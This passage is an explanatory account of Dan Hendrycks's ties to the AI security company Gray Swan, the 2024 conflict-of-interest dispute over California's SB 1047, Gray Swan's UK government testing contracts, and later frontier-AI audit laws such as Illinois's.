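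Authorship is a poor guide to who did the work. AgentHarm is unusual in that it marks its core contributors, who are Andriushchenko, Souly, Fredrikson and Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute. Neither Hendrycks nor Zou is among them. On most of the other papers, the only clue is the order of the names. Hendrycks is last on the representation engineering, HarmBench and circuit breaker papers, a place that in machine learning often goes to the senior researcher who guided the project. He is not last on any of the four joint papers after July 2024. That would fit a smaller role at Gray Swan, but the order of names can vary even for a single paper. Zou is fourth on D-REX but second in Gray Swan's listing of it. The number of names can vary too. The UK AI Security Institute credits 17 people with *Security Challenges*, while the version in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference,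 lists 15.

The author lists also don't show who owns a result. CAIS calls the 2023 jailbreak paper "our work", and Gray Swan writes that "we published" the method, though the paper came out a year before the company launched. In late 2026 Gray Swan's research page still listed over a dozen papers that Hendrycks wrote without Zou, Kolter or Fredrikson, the oldest from 2018. Gray Swan seems to have compiled the page from its founders' past work, including Hendrycks's, and never removed his. Establishing whether CMU, CAIS or Gray Swan holds rights in circuit breakers would require a contract, a licence or a patent.

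## Ownership, advisory roles and the dispute over SB 1047

Most of the evidence about Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan comes from a public argument in July 2024, when critics accused him of promoting SB 1047, a bill that could make the company money.

### The events of July 2024

On 2 July, Hendrycks testified for SB 1047 before the California State Assembly's judiciary committee. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), he introduced himself as an AI researcher and the director of CAIS, and said the CAIS Action Fund was a co-sponsor of the bill. He described his research but did not mention Gray Swan.

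Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who testified against the bill, told the committee that he had co-founded four companies. Legislators at the hearing learned about Stoica's business interests but not about Hendrycks's. This does not prove that Hendrycks was hiding anything. Stoica probably mentioned his companies as a credential, witnesses had only about two minutes each, and Hendrycks had already listed Gray Swan as an affiliation on the circuit breaker paper in June.

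Gray Swan launched on Tuesday 16 July. By the next day, Hendrycks was replying online to people who saw a conflict of interest. On 19 July, *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024) set out the accusation at length on Pirate Wires. One copy is dated 19 June, which must be a mistake, because the article discusses the July testimony and the launch. On 25 July, Gray Swan published its statement on the bill and announced that Hendrycks would give up his stake.

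The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so it never created a market.

### What the bill required

The bill covered models whose training used more than 10^26 calculations and cost over $100 million, and some large modified versions of them. The version current during the dispute was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 3 July.

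The bill required developers to write a safety protocol before training such a model. The protocol had to name specific tests and the results that would give "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk of a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical or biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess it and put reasonable safeguards in place. Developers could do all of this themselves.

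From 2028, these developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would check whether the developer had met its duties under this part of the bill, report any failures and assess the company's internal controls. The final text, which the California Legislature passed in August, brought the first audits forward to 2026.

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The CAIS Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice sponsored it. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that promote it and often help to draft it.

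Accounts differ on how much of the bill the Action Fund wrote. Gorrell claimed that it wrote the bill "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, had said on a podcast in May that it gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Hendrycks played a big role in the drafting. Calvin's account does not rule out a large role, because advisers can shape a text a great deal even when a legislator makes the final decisions.

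*SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, lists mandatory outside audits from 2028 among the committee's own proposed amendments. That listing is a reason to doubt that Hendrycks's side simply wrote the audits into the bill, though the Action Fund may have suggested or supported the idea.

### The case against Hendrycks

Pirate Wires charged that Hendrycks had co-founded a company that sold AI testing while the lobbying arm of his nonprofit helped shape a bill that would make testing compulsory. The charge does not depend on Gray Swan becoming an auditor. An accounting firm such as PwC could carry out the audit, but the developer would still need test results to show the auditor, and Shade, Gray Swan's automated red-teaming product, could supply them.

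Parts of the bill support this argument. Developers had to name their tests, and hiring a respected outside company would have been an easy way to show they took the duty seriously. The August text strengthened this incentive, because a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

Hendrycks's testimony also supports it. He told the committee that companies' voluntary promises were not the most reliable way to ensure safety, so he evidently expected the law to produce more or better testing than companies would do without it. Some of that extra work would probably have gone to testing firms.

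Gray Swan would probably have benefited modestly from SB 1047, though the amount is hard to estimate. The bill applied to only a few very large developers, which had already promised to test their models and would not have had to buy tests from outside.

Gorrell also argued that Hendrycks could gain enormous power over the industry if Gray Swan's tests became the standard for judging whether a model was safe. This argument is much less convincing. Under the July text, developers chose their own tests and had to consider guidance from a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and from the federal standards institute, so Gray Swan would have had to compete for influence like any other company.

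Pirate Wires corrected the article twice. Gorrell had originally written that the Frontier Model Division could designate the auditors. This made the charge look stronger, since political connections would matter more if the state chose the auditors. The mistake may have come from the June version of the bill, which had the agency accredit auditors until the amendments of 3 July removed that provision.

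The other correction concerned the order of three events: Wiener contacting CAIS, CAIS setting up the Action Fund, and the Action Fund becoming a sponsor. This order has little bearing on whether Hendrycks could profit. After both corrections, the article still described the audits as assessments of a model's safety and potential harms, although the bill called for audits of the developer's compliance.

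Pirate Wires, the publisher, had interests of its own. Its founder, Mike Solana, was also an executive at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and much of the technology industry opposed the bill. Those interests are a good reason to check Gorrell's claims against the bill, but they do not make the claims false. Gray Swan confirmed Hendrycks's stake six days later.

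### The replies

Hendrycks compared the audits to PwC's work. He said auditors would ask "did you actually do the stuff you said you did", not whether the testing was good enough. This fairly describes most of the audit section, which emphasizes compliance and internal controls.

But the bill did not draw this distinction as clearly as he did. It required an auditor to check every duty in the section, including some that involved judgement, such as putting "reasonable" safeguards in place. An auditor probably could not confirm that a developer had chosen tests sufficient for reasonable assurance without forming some view of the tests.

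He also said that Gray Swan did not intend or plan to offer the audits, and that as an advisor he was not involved in any such efforts. Gorrell objected that having no plans to offer audits did not rule them out. Gray Swan then said that it was not, and would not become, a compliance auditing company. It also said that it took no position on SB 1047, that its business model did not depend on the bill, and that it built products for AI developers of every size.

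This answers the accusation about audits but does not fully answer the one about testing, because a company that refuses to do audits can still sell more tests when a law requires testing. The best way to check the claim that the business did not depend on the bill is to see whether anyone was paying Gray Swan before the bill existed.

### The UK government contracts

Contracts Finder (2024), the British government's register of public contracts, lists a £128,770 award to Gray Swan for research on "Robust Safeguards and Offensive Cyber Capability Measurement". The work ran from 29 January to 25 March 2024. It began before Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February and almost six months before Gray Swan's public launch.

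The buyer was Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which chose Gray Swan by direct award, without a competitive tender. In the redacted contract, *Robust Safeguards and Offensive Cyber Capability Measurement*, the department asked for progress meetings and written reports every week.

Gorrell mentioned this contract but not a larger one that was under way when the article appeared. Contracts Finder lists the larger contract at £440,000, for work from 28 June to 27 October 2024. The listed supplier is "Grey Swan Security Inc", evidently a misspelling of Gray Swan Security, Inc., the name in the earlier contract. The company was to build hacking exercises that measure how well AI models can attack computer systems, and a benchmark of how easily attackers can get AI agents to bypass their safeguards.

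The contracts support Gray Swan's claim that it had a business without SB 1047. They also support part of the charge against Hendrycks, because Gray Swan was already being paid to measure the danger of major cyberattacks, one of the critical harms that the bill would have made developers test for. Gorrell also suggested that the earlier contract left the company well placed to sponsor similar legislation in Britain, but this is speculation, as both contracts were for technical research.

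### Hendrycks's titles and his stake

People described Hendrycks's role at Gray Swan in several ways during 2024.

| Description | Who used it | When |
|---|---|---|
| "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor" | Gray Swan's website, as Gorrell quoted it | July |
| "an advisor" | Hendrycks, in a reply to critics | July |
| "one of our advisors" | Gray Swan, in its statement | July |
| An investor | Goldman, in Fortune | November |

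All of these could be true at once, since a founder often receives shares and may then give only part-time advice. Hendrycks was accurate when he called himself an advisor, but he left out the part of his title that mattered most to his critics. Gray Swan also left it out of its statement, although the statement's heading mentioned the bill and "Our Founding Team", and Hendrycks was the only person whose position changed.

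"Investor" is the least certain description of Hendrycks because it suggests that he put money into the company, which neither Gray Swan nor Gorrell reported. He could equally have received shares for helping to start it. The size and terms of his stake are not public.

Gray Swan said Hendrycks had decided to give up his whole stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and would continue as an unpaid advisor without equity. The announcement did not confirm a completed sale.

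Some later evidence suggests that Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan as planned. In November 2024, he became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models, at a salary of $12 a year. In a statement about the new role, he said that he had no equity in the company, "as with other advisory roles". If he was still advising Gray Swan, this implies that he no longer held the stake by then. It is not public who received it or whether anyone paid for it.

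Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan was worth nowhere near $20 million, according to a footnote in a sympathetic account of the campaign for SB 1047 on the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author openly supported the bill. The main text credits Hendrycks with giving away about that much equity in an AI company after attacks on his lobbying, but the footnote explains that the figure refers to shares in Elon Musk's xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down.

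Hendrycks announced the divestment two months before the veto, when the bill still had a good chance of becoming law. If he completed it promptly, he gave up the shares while the bill could still have raised their value. But he almost certainly held them when he testified on 2 July, and divesting later could not change what legislators knew that day. An unpaid adviser can also want a company to succeed for non-financial reasons, although that is a much weaker conflict than owning part of it.

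### Gray Swan in 2026

In May 2026, Gray Swan raised $40 million in a round led by two venture capital firms, Wing Venture Capital and Madrona. The other investors included the venture arm of the data company Snowflake, whose customers can build Gray Swan's protection into the AI systems they run on Snowflake's platform. In the announcement, Link named only Fredrikson and Kolter as founders and identified one earlier investor, Magarac Venture Partners. Funding announcements rarely list every shareholder, so this one adds little evidence about Hendrycks's stake.

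Link also told customers that regulation was tightening around the world and quickly raising the cost of using unsecured AI. This does not contradict Gray Swan's 2024 statement, which was about one bill. But it is reasonable to conclude that the company now thinks regulation helps sell its products, which is close to what Gorrell had argued.

In November 2026, Gray Swan's leadership page listed Fredrikson, Kolter, chief strategy officer Rob Jenks and chief product officer Spencer Whitman, but not Zou or Hendrycks. The page includes only senior managers, so an unpaid adviser would not be on it, and Zou could still work for the company in another post. It is unclear whether either man now has a role at Gray Swan.

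A different conflict of interest has become more important as the company has grown. Gray Swan publishes safety scores for models made by its customers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also scores its own work. In December 2026, it added results to its Frontier Hazard Tracker for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet".

The tracker's published methodology includes an independence policy, whose value depends on how it deals with paying customers and Gray Swan's own products. Some of the company's other practices also affect how far outsiders can trust the scores. Gray Swan tests models anonymously in Arena contests, which makes it harder for contestants to favour or target a particular developer. It keeps its benchmark questions private so they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests exactly.

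### Audits after SB 1047

Illinois has since enacted an audit requirement much like the one in SB 1047. The law will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor will examine the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls, the same two subjects that audits under SB 1047 would have covered.

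Gray Swan does not appear to offer these audits. Its website does not list compliance audits among its services, and in 2024 it promised not to become a compliance auditor.

The Illinois law might exclude Gray Swan as an auditor in any case. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. Before the governor signed the law, McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* described an exception for payment for the audit. Gray Swan also earns fees for separate testing work from several of the developers that would need an audit, and it is uncertain whether those fees would count as a financial interest.

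The law could still bring the company some business. Large developers must state in their transparency reports how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. They do not have to use any, but they would have to disclose that publicly, which gives them a modest incentive to hire a company like Gray Swan.
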